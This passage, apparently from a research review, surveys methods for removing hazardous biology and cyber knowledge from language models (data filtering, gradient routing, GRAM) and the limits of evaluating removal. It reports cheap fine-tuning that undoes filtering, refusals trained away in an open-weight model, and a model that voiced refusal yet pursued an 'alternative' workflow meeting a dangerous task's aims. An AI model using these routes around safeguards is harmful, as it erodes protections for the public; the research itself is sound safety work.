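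A model can still have knowledge of viruses that its developer tried to keep out, most likely because viruses share much of their biochemistry with the cells they infect, so some of what the model learns about cells also applies to viruses. In the protein study, Maiwald and colleagues used their largest model's internals to predict which parts of a viral protein touch each other. Removing viral proteins from training lowered the precision of these predictions by only 2.8 percentage points, which fits this explanation.

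Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned Evo 2 on the excluded viral genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. Nobody outside the project can tell how much the filter had reduced those abilities, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. The protein study was designed to provide such a comparison.

### Why text and proteins may differ

Filtering withstood 10,000 steps of retraining in *Deep Ignorance*, but retraining undid it in the protein models for under $80. This is partly because the protein models were retrained more heavily. Retraining used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training for the text models, and up to about 0.4% for the protein models. Longer retraining might have undone the filtering in the text models too.

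Cost does not explain the difference. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, and conclude that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. But that run did not bring the filtered models up to the level of the unfiltered one, so $50 is not an estimate of what a full recovery would cost.

The two studies also measured recovery differently. Proteins in one family resemble each other because they share an ancestor, so training on some of them helps a model predict the rest. Facts are more independent. A paper about one virus may contain nothing that answers a question about another. We therefore expect average prediction in a field to recover faster than the ability to answer specific questions about it.

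The medical experiment supports this explanation. It used text but measured average loss, and the filtered models did catch up with the unfiltered one. So the kind of knowledge may matter more than whether the model is trained on words or amino acids. Broad familiarity with a field comes back fairly quickly, but individual facts come back only if the attacker has text that contains them.

The supply of data therefore matters. Protein sequences sit in public databases, already in the form models train on. Practical knowledge about causing harm is scattered through many documents, and some of it may not be written down at all. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most sensitive biological data. Their results give some reason to think this could work, because a model with no training data from a particular viral family generally did not learn to predict that family from the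 others.

Studies also disagree on whether larger models need less retraining to restore, as a share of their original training. Rathi and Radford found that larger text models needed less, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more. This may be because the larger text models were originally trained on more data, while the protein models were all trained on the same amount.

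### Filtering in released models

Developers already filter training data, and this is the usual safeguard for biological models. Several developers of large language models have also mentioned filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that none of the frontier developers they cited had described precisely what it removed or how it judged the result.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, disclosed more in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, while trying to keep its general coding skill. It also removed such material from the environments used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier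 of cyber capability".

On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The measures therefore doubled the failure rate, but the model still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot had slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability but not reversed it.

This is weak evidence about what filtering can achieve, because Moonshot may have left most of the model's training data unfiltered. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as Kimi K3 and different mainly in its later training. If so, it would have started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. The small effect also fits the view that finding software flaws is mostly ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Training a model from scratch on filtered data would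 help show which explanation matters more.

O'Brien called the Kimi results "pretty weak" and thought one could plausibly accuse the company of safetywashing, or using a safety measure mainly for its image. His larger worry in autumn 2026 was that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models, even though an attacker can fine-tune a model on the missing material or include that material in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* described both weaknesses, but he now thinks the paper was too rosy. It was meant to show what filtering could do, and he wishes it had argued that filtering keeps a model from learning the material but is not enough once the weights are public.

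O'Brien's experiments still show that a model can lack a body of specialised facts and lose little else that the tests measured. But he has changed his mind about how much safety this provides. A developer controls the training data only until the model is released. He thinks the makers of open-weight models have barely begun to invest even in filtering, the simplest measure available to them, and have neglected the research needed for more robust protection.

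## Training models so that the knowledge sits in removable parts

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of knowledge. A developer who wanted to offer versions with and without advanced virology would have to train two models from scratch. A filter also misses some documents, and the model learns from those as it does from any others.

A developer could instead keep the sensitive text and control where the model stores what it learns from it. Whether dangerous knowledge is separable in an ordinary model would then matter less than whether training can make it separable. Wybitul and colleagues trained six models on Wikipedia and found that steering biology into chosen weights made unlearning it less damaging, which suggests that training can make knowledge separable to some extent.

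### Why ordinary training mixes knowledge

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested how easily memorised text can be cut out of a model after ordinary training. They trained small models on children's stories, repeating 100 of the stories 128 times so the models would memorise them. In a second version, they attached a string of random tokens to each repeated story. They then looked for the neurons responsible for the memorised text and deleted them. One method removed the random strings very effectively but worked poorly on the natural stories.

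Their explanation is that a model memorises a natural story with the same machinery it uses for language in general, whereas memorising a random string uses none of that machinery. They also prove, for a simplified network, that training favours this kind of reuse. A hazardous document that reads like any other scientific paper is closer to the natural stories than to the random strings, so we expect it to be hard to remove after training too.

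### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which weights may learn from which text. In a simplified form, each training step changes a weight w by

w ← w − η · m(z, w) · ∂L(z)/∂w

where z is a piece of training text, L(z) is the loss on it and η is the step size. The mask m(z, w) is 1 if the text may change the weight and 0 if it may not. In ordinary training, the mask is always 1.

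The mask affects only learning, so the model can still use all its weights to predict the text. If a developer routed every text about sourdough to one small group of neurons, the model could use its general knowledge of flour to predict those texts, but most of what it learned from them would end up in that group. The developer could then delete the group.

Cloud and colleagues tried this with a model of 28 million weights trained on children's stories. They treated stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland as the forget set, added spare neurons, and routed words from those stories to the spare neurons during training. They then deleted those neurons and briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair the damage. When every forget story had a label, filtering resisted retraining better than routing did. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did,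 although the model became worse at predicting the stories it was supposed to keep.

### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage over filtering, which used the same labels, to absorption, the tendency of knowledge from unlabelled text to go into the same chosen weights as knowledge from similar labelled text. If a developer labels only half of the texts about sourdough, the chosen neurons learn about sourdough from that half. When the model then trains on an unlabelled text about sourdough, those neurons already help to predict it, so the other weights learn less from it.

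In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights and routed only the word "California" to a single entry in the list of activations. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

They also tried to confine virology to part of a model with 700 million weights by routing 20 common biology words, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen neurons at first damaged the model's predictions of general text even more than those of WMDP's biology forget set. After a short repair and brief retraining on two documents from the forget set, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before deletion on that set, but only 0.03 higher on general text. Excluding the 20 routed words from the calculation hardly changed the result, so routing had affected more than those words. The 0.18 increase is modest,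 equivalent to giving the right token a probability about 17% lower.

The initial damage to general text probably occurred because the general weights had come to depend on the neurons meant for deletion. Ghosal and colleagues found this dependence when they used a similar method to confine repeated stories. Their model learned general language more slowly, and deleting the chosen neurons did more harm the longer training had lasted. Confining knowledge to known neurons therefore doesn't make it separable unless the rest of the model also learns to work without them.

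### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) introduces selective gradient masking, a version of gradient routing that trains a model to keep dangerous knowledge in removable parts. The method sets aside a small part of every layer and treats text in three ways.

| Training text | Weights that predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as belonging to the forget set | All | Only those set aside |
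| Confidently labelled as harmless | All except those set aside | All except those set aside |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer zeroes the set-aside weights. The method also blocks changes to the remaining weights more completely than the earlier method of Cloud and colleagues, which masked the gradient as it passed back through certain activations. That masking still let forget-set text change some of the remaining weights, and it disturbed learning elsewhere in the network.

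To measure absorption, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to confine the Spanish. In one run, they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had trained on the same English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. They define leakage as the ratio of these two numbers:

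965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 = 0.7%

Filtering has 100% leakage by this definition, since the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. With selective gradient masking, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text had no label. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

Shilov and colleagues then checked which weights unlabelled text would change. Relative to their size, the set-aside weights received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English, as absorption predicts. The other weights received similarly strong updates from both languages, so the size of the updates can't fully explain the low leakage. The test was also easy, because the researchers chose the unlabelled stories at random and Spanish is easy to distinguish from English.

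### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology articles as the forget set. Biology made up 3.7% of the dataset's 3.7 billion tokens. In each layer, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Wikipedia's own topic classifier labeled each article with one main subject, so plenty of biology remained in articles with other labels.

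They compared masking against two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less computing power an ordinary model would need to predict the same text equally well. The aim is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
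|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

The filters' penalties on general knowledge are negative because the filtered models trained for just as long, with more general text replacing what the filters removed.

Masking removed slightly more biology than the strict filter, even though the masked model had trained on all the medical and chemical articles. Absorption would explain this, because the biology in those articles could have gone into the set-aside weights. Masking gave similar results when the forget set was military and warfare articles. But a 38% penalty on neighbouring fields is large, and a medical researcher would notice it more than the small penalty on general knowledge.

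The masked model was also bad at biology before deletion, with a penalty of 85%, so much of the separation came from preventing the model from learning biology well. That would not matter to a developer who only wanted a safe model, but a vetted laboratory would get little from the full version. A looser variant reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%, and deletion then raised it to 88%.

Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on an equal mix of biology and other text until they predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. The model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology. The masked model needed 92 million, the same as the strictly filtered one, and the weakly filtered one needed 85 million. Restoring the masked model took about two-thirds as much biology text as the whole dataset contained, which was about 137 million tokens.

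A model that is worse in general might have further to recover, so the researchers compared the masked model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when those models matched its general knowledge. In this comparison, the masked model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one. Its knowledge of biology improved faster at the start, which suggests that masking had removed some of that knowledge only superficially.

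### How GRAM works

Selective gradient masking sets aside one group of weights for one subject. GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, gives each of several subjects its own. Roland and colleagues developed it at the research company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, and published it in July 2026. Its main test worked like this:

1. Before training, the developer adds four small modules to every MLP block, one for each dual-use subject. Each module has a tenth as many neurons as the main block. The main blocks and all the other shared weights, such as those for attention, form the core.
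2. On a batch of general text, the core makes the prediction and learns from it. One time in five, a randomly chosen module takes part as well, so that the core works both with and without the modules.
3. On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the batch, and the core learns from it half the time.
4. When someone uses the model, the developer leaves on the modules that this user may have and deletes the others.

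The output of a block is

y = E₀(x) + Σ mᵢEᵢ(x)

where E₀ is the core block, Eᵢ is module i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. This resembles a mixture of experts, but GRAM has no router that picks experts for each token. The developer's labels determine what each module specialises in, whereas the experts in ordinary mixture-of-experts models rarely specialise by subject.

The general weights learned from about half of the virology batches, although Anthropic's summary describes them as frozen while the model learns from dual-use text. Some virology therefore probably remained in the model after deletion.

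### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report their results as a compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary one, the baseline, that trained on all the data. They record the baseline's loss on a subject throughout training and fit the curve

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants. Reading the curve backwards gives the step at which the baseline reached any particular loss. The compute ratio is

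step at which the baseline reached the model's loss ÷ step at which it reached its own final loss

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology text is 2.60 at step 6,000 and 2.50 at the end. If a GRAM model without its virology module has a loss of 2.60 on the same text, it predicts that text as well as the baseline did at step 6,000. Its compute ratio is therefore 6,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.6.

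This doesn't mean that the model has kept 60% of the baseline's knowledge of virology. The difference in loss is only 0.10, equivalent to giving the right token a probability about 10% lower. Even a model that knew no virology wouldn't score near zero, because predicting a virology paper is largely predicting scientific English. The most useful comparison is with a filtered model, which knows English equally well but was never trained on virology.

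Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on children's stories, using a model with 26 million weights in which four topics, such as alien encounters, could be switched on or off. They compared it with filtering and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a model to be as uncertain as possible in its predictions on the forget set.

| Method | Other topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
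|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to filtering on every measure, while retraining reversed nearly all of MaxEnt's effect.

The tests on stories also showed that letting the core learn from a topic makes the model better at that topic but leaves more of it behind after deletion. When the core never learned from the four special topics, the score was 0.69 on removed topics and 0.88 on kept topics. When it always learned from them, the scores rose to 0.89 and 1.04.

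If a module took part in every general training batch, the core came to depend on the modules, and its score on other topics fell to 0.79 once they were removed. Ghosal and colleagues had found the same problem. GRAM avoids most of it by including modules in only some of these batches.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main test used models with 800 million weights. They were trained on about 16 billion tokens of general web text, computer code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects. These were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised or private code. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the data, which is much closer to the rarity of hazardous text than biology's share of Wikipedia is.

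Roland and colleagues included general scientific papers in the core data and processed them the same way as the special ones. Otherwise, a model without the virology module might have done badly on virology papers only because it had never seen a paper's layout.

GRAM again closely matched filtering, both on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. It produced five versions of the model from one training run, while filtering needed five runs. With the virology module on, GRAM scored about 0.98 on virology. When the researchers turned the module up gradually, the score rose smoothly and performance on general text stayed the same.

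A simpler method did about as well. It trains a model on filtered data, then trains a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, on each special subject. This suggests that keeping the subject out of the shared weights matters most, and that more than one method can do it. GRAM did better when several subjects were turned on at once. Turning on all four modules left its virology score unchanged, but turning on all four adapters made the other model worse at everything. One GRAM model can therefore provide all 16 combinations of the four subjects.

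### When half the labels are missing

GRAM's advantage was clearest when the researchers removed half of the labels, in a test on models with 400 million weights and smaller modules. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general text. GRAM turned on the core and every module when training on this text, and let them all learn from it.

After deletion, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99. This 0.03 gap is too small for general damage to the model to explain the 0.25 gap on the removed subjects.

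Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption, though they did not test that explanation directly. They also removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier would make the same kinds of mistakes repeatedly, such as missing dangerous passages in documents about farming. If none of those passages had labels, there might be no similar labelled text to draw their knowledge into the removable part. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers some encouragement. Its version of the method removed various kinds of cheating from models with up to 8 billion weights, even though the monitor that labelled the cheating always missed some kinds.

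### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and increased the data in proportion. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size they compared. Scores on the removed subjects fell as the models grew, so larger models without a module were further behind the baseline. The researchers suggest that a small model gets better at virology text mostly by getting better at language in general, whereas a larger baseline also learns more about virology itself, which a model without the module can't match.

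The trend is encouraging for separability, but it doesn't show that larger models become safer. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, and were worse only relative to a baseline that had improved even more.

Resistance to retraining also grew with model size, but the design of the test accounts for some of this. The attacker always had about half a million tokens from each removed subject. That was about 22% of the smallest model's original training text on the subject, but only about 0.2% of the largest model's. The two largest sizes had only one training run each. At 5 billion weights, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the subject it kept, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in their training procedure.

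### Which words become harder to predict

Roland and colleagues measured how deleting a module changed the loss on individual tokens in three sentences, one each from virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. The loss rose on a small set of specialised terms. In the nuclear physics sentence, words such as "fission" became much harder to predict, while the loss on grammatical words hardly changed. Turning the module back on removed nearly all of the increase.

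This is roughly what we would expect if the module carried tail computation, meaning processing active on only a tiny share of inputs. It also helps explain why deleting a module reduces average performance so little, since most tokens in most texts don't depend on the module.

But a GRAM module that is switched on processes every token, including "the", and the loss shows only where that processing makes a difference. The pattern also appeared with MaxEnt, which mostly suppresses knowledge, so we can't use the pattern to tell suppression from removal. Even if the modules do carry tail computation, training put it there, so we learn little from them about how an ordinary model organises rare knowledge.

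The researchers chose the three sentences to illustrate the effect, so other text may behave differently. Shilov and colleagues found that masking raised the loss broadly across tokens in whole biology articles, not just on a few. A skill such as diagnosing a failed experiment might also depend on the order and relevance of ordinary words, which an analysis of specialised terms would miss.

### What the modules have not separated

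All of GRAM's scores measure how well a model predicts text. Roland and colleagues did not test whether deleting a module stops a model from answering WMDP questions or helping with a task. Their retraining attack also used only half a million tokens, compared with 92 million in the Wikipedia study and about 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, so GRAM may be easier to undo than the results suggest.

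The modules separated whole subjects from the rest of the training data, which is easier than separating dangerous virology from ordinary virology. A public version without the virology module would lose both kinds of virology. GRAM proposes giving vaccine researchers a version with the module on, but that works only while a company controls the weights. Before releasing the weights openly, the developer would have to delete the module for everyone. Damage to a neighbouring field such as immunology might also not show up in the score on general text.

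GRAM has not been used in any production model, and Anthropic says "we're not sure it ever will be". Nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training could teach the core to do some of what the modules did, or make it depend on them again.

Roland and colleagues accept that better routing can't solve every problem of entanglement. Cloud and colleagues argue only that routing may offer a better trade-off, because removing one capability may necessarily harm another that depends on it.

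In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) show one limit on what deletion can achieve. They trained a model with a billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each article had its own combination of removable neurons, and all the articles shared other neurons. Facts specific to an article gathered in its own neurons without anyone labelling them, because text about other subjects rarely overwrote them there.

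Switching off an article's neurons removed most of the facts that appeared only in that article. The model kept facts that other articles also contained, along with some unique facts that it could infer from the other articles. A model retrained without the article could also predict those facts. A dangerous fact that follows from ordinary biology could survive deletion in the same way.

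## What evaluations can and cannot show about removed knowledge

Suppose a developer has tried to remove virology from a model, and the model now scores 26% on a four-option test where guessing gives 25%. The knowledge may be absent from the weights, or it may be present but suppressed. The tester may also have failed to elicit it, perhaps because the model refused to answer or had no time to reason. Even if the knowledge is absent, it may be so easy to supply or work out that removing it gives little protection.

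The score alone can't separate these four explanations, but further tests can.

| Explanations to separate | Evidence that separates them |
|---|---|
| Absent, or suppressed | Retrain the model on other facts, and do the same to a model that never had the knowledge. A larger gain in the first model points to suppression. |
| Absent, or not elicited | Change the format, allow more reasoning and use a version that doesn't refuse. Check that the original model does well under the same conditions. |
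| Suppressed, or not elicited | See whether better prompting is enough to bring the knowledge out, or whether the weights have to change. |
| Absent, or absent but easy to supply | Give the model a relevant document, a search tool or more time, and see whether it can then do the task. |
| Suppressed, or absent but easy to supply | Take away documents and tools, then retrain on text that doesn't contain the answers. Only suppressed knowledge should return. |
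| Not elicited, or absent but easy to supply | Read the model's reasoning and searches to see whether it recalled the answer, derived it or found it. |

More than one explanation can apply to the same model. For example, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lacked most of the facts but could use them when the prompt supplied them. The difference between suppressed and unelicited knowledge is also a matter of degree, since a clever prompt may be enough to get past one model's refusal, while getting past another's may require fine-tuning.

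### Refusals that look like ignorance

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, released in August 2025, scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After they trained it further, partly to stop it refusing, it did better than OpenAI's baseline for human experts.

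Testers can count a refusal as a wrong answer or leave the question out of the score, and both choices can mislead. A model that refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets 8 of the other 10 right scores 8% by the first rule and 80% by the second. The 8% probably understates the model's knowledge, while the 80% may overstate it if the model refused the hardest questions.

For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, assessed pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On its test about especially dangerous pathogens, an older model, Claude Opus 4, refused over 90% of the questions but outscored GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered. SecureBio also found that refusals could contain the answer. On one planning task, GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run, then often researched an "alternative" workflow that met many of the original task's criteria.

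Safeguards can change while the underlying model stays the same. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one model with different safeguards. An early variant without the outer classifiers rarely refused a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. Refusal rates can also change after release. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the share of a set of harmless biology prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. Testing whether knowledge is gone therefore requires a version of the model without refusals or classifiers, which usually only the developer can provide.

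### How many prompts a rare behaviour takes

Even a model that never refuses can pass a test because the test didn't touch on what it knows. If a behaviour appears on a share p of prompts, the chance that n random prompts all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a behaviour that appears on one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random prompts misses it with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs

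n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

prompts. If the grader recognises the behaviour only half the time, the number doubles. A service that handles ten million prompts a day would meanwhile produce the behaviour about a thousand times a day.

By the same formula, if 1,000 random prompts turn up nothing, the tester can rule out only rates above about 1 in 330, with 95% confidence.

Targeted prompts make the problem much smaller. If specialists write prompts on the right subject and the behaviour appears on one in 20 of them, 59 prompts are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it. Targeted prompts are also closer to what an attacker would type. But they work only for dangers that the testers thought of. SecureBio's pathogen test covers a few groups of viruses that a panel of experts considered most worrying, so a low score is weak evidence about any others.

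Multiple-choice tests can also miss a small amount of surviving knowledge, because its effect on the score can be mistaken for lucky guessing. Guessing on all 1,273 biology questions in WMDP gives a score between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of cases. A model that still knew 38 of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 27.2% on average, which is within the range expected from guessing. A developer could therefore report complete removal even if those 38 answers included the most useful facts.

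### What a WMDP score measures

Much of the research on removing hazardous knowledge relies on WMDP, so the benchmark's weaknesses affect many of the findings. One weakness is that models can answer many of the questions without the hazardous knowledge, which is why *Deep Ignorance* used stricter versions. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that options such as "All of the above" were usually correct when they appeared, and that a small Gemma model tended to choose them wherever they were in the list. The model answered 172 questions correctly under every ordering of the options, and for 39 of those it did so even without seeing the question.

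A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may still be using relevant knowledge. Suppose the options are "rolling pin", "proving basket", "oven" and "yeast". A model might pick "yeast" because it is the only ingredient, or because it infers that the question was about what makes dough rise. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a way to tell these apart, in which models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. If they choose correctly but guess the wrong question, the item has a shortcut. This check matters for tests of removed knowledge because discarding every item that a model can solve from the options alone would also discard some that it solved by knowing biology.

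Results also depend on how answers are scored. A tester can compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D, or those it gives to the text of each answer. Feng and colleagues found that retraining restored unlearned models to roughly the original's accuracy when they scored the letters, but not when they scored the text. The difference was largest for models unlearned with NPO. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Pal (2025) examined twelve unlearning methods on WMDP and concluded that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates their success because it does not measure what the model writes when it answers freely.

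The problem is older than WMDP. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) re-examined a model that had been trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The unlearning appeared successful on the makers' own measure of familiarity with the books, but the gap between the model and the original shrank when the researchers used trivia questions instead.

WMDP is also only an indirect measure of how much practical help a model can give. Li and colleagues reasonably kept dangerous details out of a public test, but they say that the parts about building a biological agent consist mainly of knowledge that someone with little skill can readily find online. Removing such facts from a model would be more likely to inconvenience an attacker than to stop one. The questions also don't test whether a model can plan a series of experiments or work out why one failed.

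WMDP no longer distinguishes between the strongest models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives an expert baseline of 60.5% on the biology questions and uses it as part of a warning threshold, though it also states that multiple-choice tests represent real threats poorly. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists four open-weight models with scores from 78.1% to 86.4%, all far past that threshold. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds the same pattern across most public multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge. A drop in the WMDP score can still show that a removal method changed something, but the score is weak evidence of how dangerous a strong model was before the removal.

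### Expert questions and agentic tasks

SecureBio's tests are much closer to laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, some with images, about practical problems such as why an experiment failed. The model scores on a question only if it selects every correct answer, so guessing adds little to its score. World Class Bio has 96 questions on knowledge that only a few specialists have. The model must write its own answers, which testers grade against a list of required and forbidden points.

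GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the virology test, higher than any human expert who had taken it, and 53.2% on World Class Bio. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that a newer model, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026, scored 68% on World Class Bio. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, showed mixed changes, with no further clear jump.

Agentic tests give a model tools and a task instead of questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which SecureBio uses, argues that such tests should resemble how people now use models, with search and software available, and that a program should check the result where possible. In another agentic test, GPT-5.6 Sol had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and it recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average.

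That last result bears directly on removal, because the model was working from a document it had been given. Part of SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 is also directly relevant. Given a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished study SecureBio's experts knew about. It can't have remembered the study, so it must have worked out the experiments from general knowledge. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI built on the same idea, in which a model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments. The scores will be noisy with so few experiments, but tests of this kind measure what a model can work out, which a developer relying on knowledge having been removed would need to know.

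A low score on an agentic task is harder to interpret than a low score on a quiz. GPT-5.5 sometimes lost marks on *ABC-Bench* through simple slips unrelated to biology, such as badly indented code. Agentic tasks are therefore awkward for removal research, which mostly uses small models. A model with 7 billion weights would probably fail at long laboratory planning whether or not it knew any virology, so its failure wouldn't show that a method had removed anything. WMDP remains in use partly because small models can score well above chance on it.

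A good agentic score also does not establish that a model could help someone in a real laboratory. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written or simulated tasks may not predict performance at the bench. It also cites a finding that a model's refusals were a poor guide to the risk of the protein sequences it produced, so tests of a model's verbal responses can miss risks in the sequences it designs.

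### Measuring a model after an attack

For an open-weight model, the version the developer releases matters less than the most dangerous version someone else could make from it. In their study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to make that version themselves. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing and to do as well as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, gave it tools, and tested the result. They did not release the altered models.

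According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help with creating known threats. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

On the first point, the altered model did worse on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. On the second, it was generally the strongest open model in biology, but on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to attackers without advancing the frontier much.

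The study also includes a small test of data filtering. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data had not been reduced this way. After refusals were trained away in both models, they did about equally well on biology. The reduction therefore seems to have had little effect, though halving the text is much milder than removing it, and the models may have differed in other ways. Testing the released model, which refused the most sensitive questions, would have made the safeguards look much stronger.

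Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and from web browsing, so the attack mainly drew out knowledge the model already had and let it look up the rest. Wallace and colleagues did not train the model on the documents the filter had removed, and they acknowledge that doing so might have made it more capable. A developer who claims that filtering makes a model safe needs that experiment most. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights, yet the protein models showed that fine-tuning on the missing data can undo the filtering cheaply.

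Reports on later releases also make comparisons with other open models. The report on Code World Model, a model for programming, compared it with three others on WMDP and found that it scored lowest. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates its open-weight model, Beam, as "Limited" in biological, chemical and cyber risk and in loss of control, which the company defines as not materially expanding the threats relative to comparable open models. The company filtered out sexual content and personal data, and says it will add filters for individual kinds of harm later. It also reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, a figure that applies to the model as shipped rather than after an attack.

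Comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense for a single release, because an attacker gains little from a model that is no better than one they already have. But the comparison can fail over many releases. If ten models in a row each score two points higher than the best one before, no single increase seems significant, but the last model is 20 points above the starting level. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

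### Probes that find what was never there

Besides missing knowledge a model still has, a test can be so powerful that it produces the right answer from a model that never knew it. An evaluator may then conclude that unlearning failed when it worked.

*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines one such probe. A soft token is a list of numbers that takes the place of a word in the model's input. Unlike the numbers for a real word, these can take any value, so a program can adjust them until the model produces a chosen text. The researchers used TOFU, the questions about invented authors, and counted how many soft tokens they needed to make a model give the right answer. For Llama 2, the average was 2.95 when the model had learned about the invented authors, between 3.06 and 3.40 after each of seven kinds of unlearning,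 and 3.07 when the model had never seen them. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The next test used strings of random characters. One soft token could bring out 150 characters, and ten could bring out more than 400. Since no model could have learned these strings, the probe was in effect writing the answer into the input.

The strength of any such evidence depends on a ratio:

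chance that the probe succeeds if the knowledge is there ÷ chance that it succeeds if the knowledge was never there

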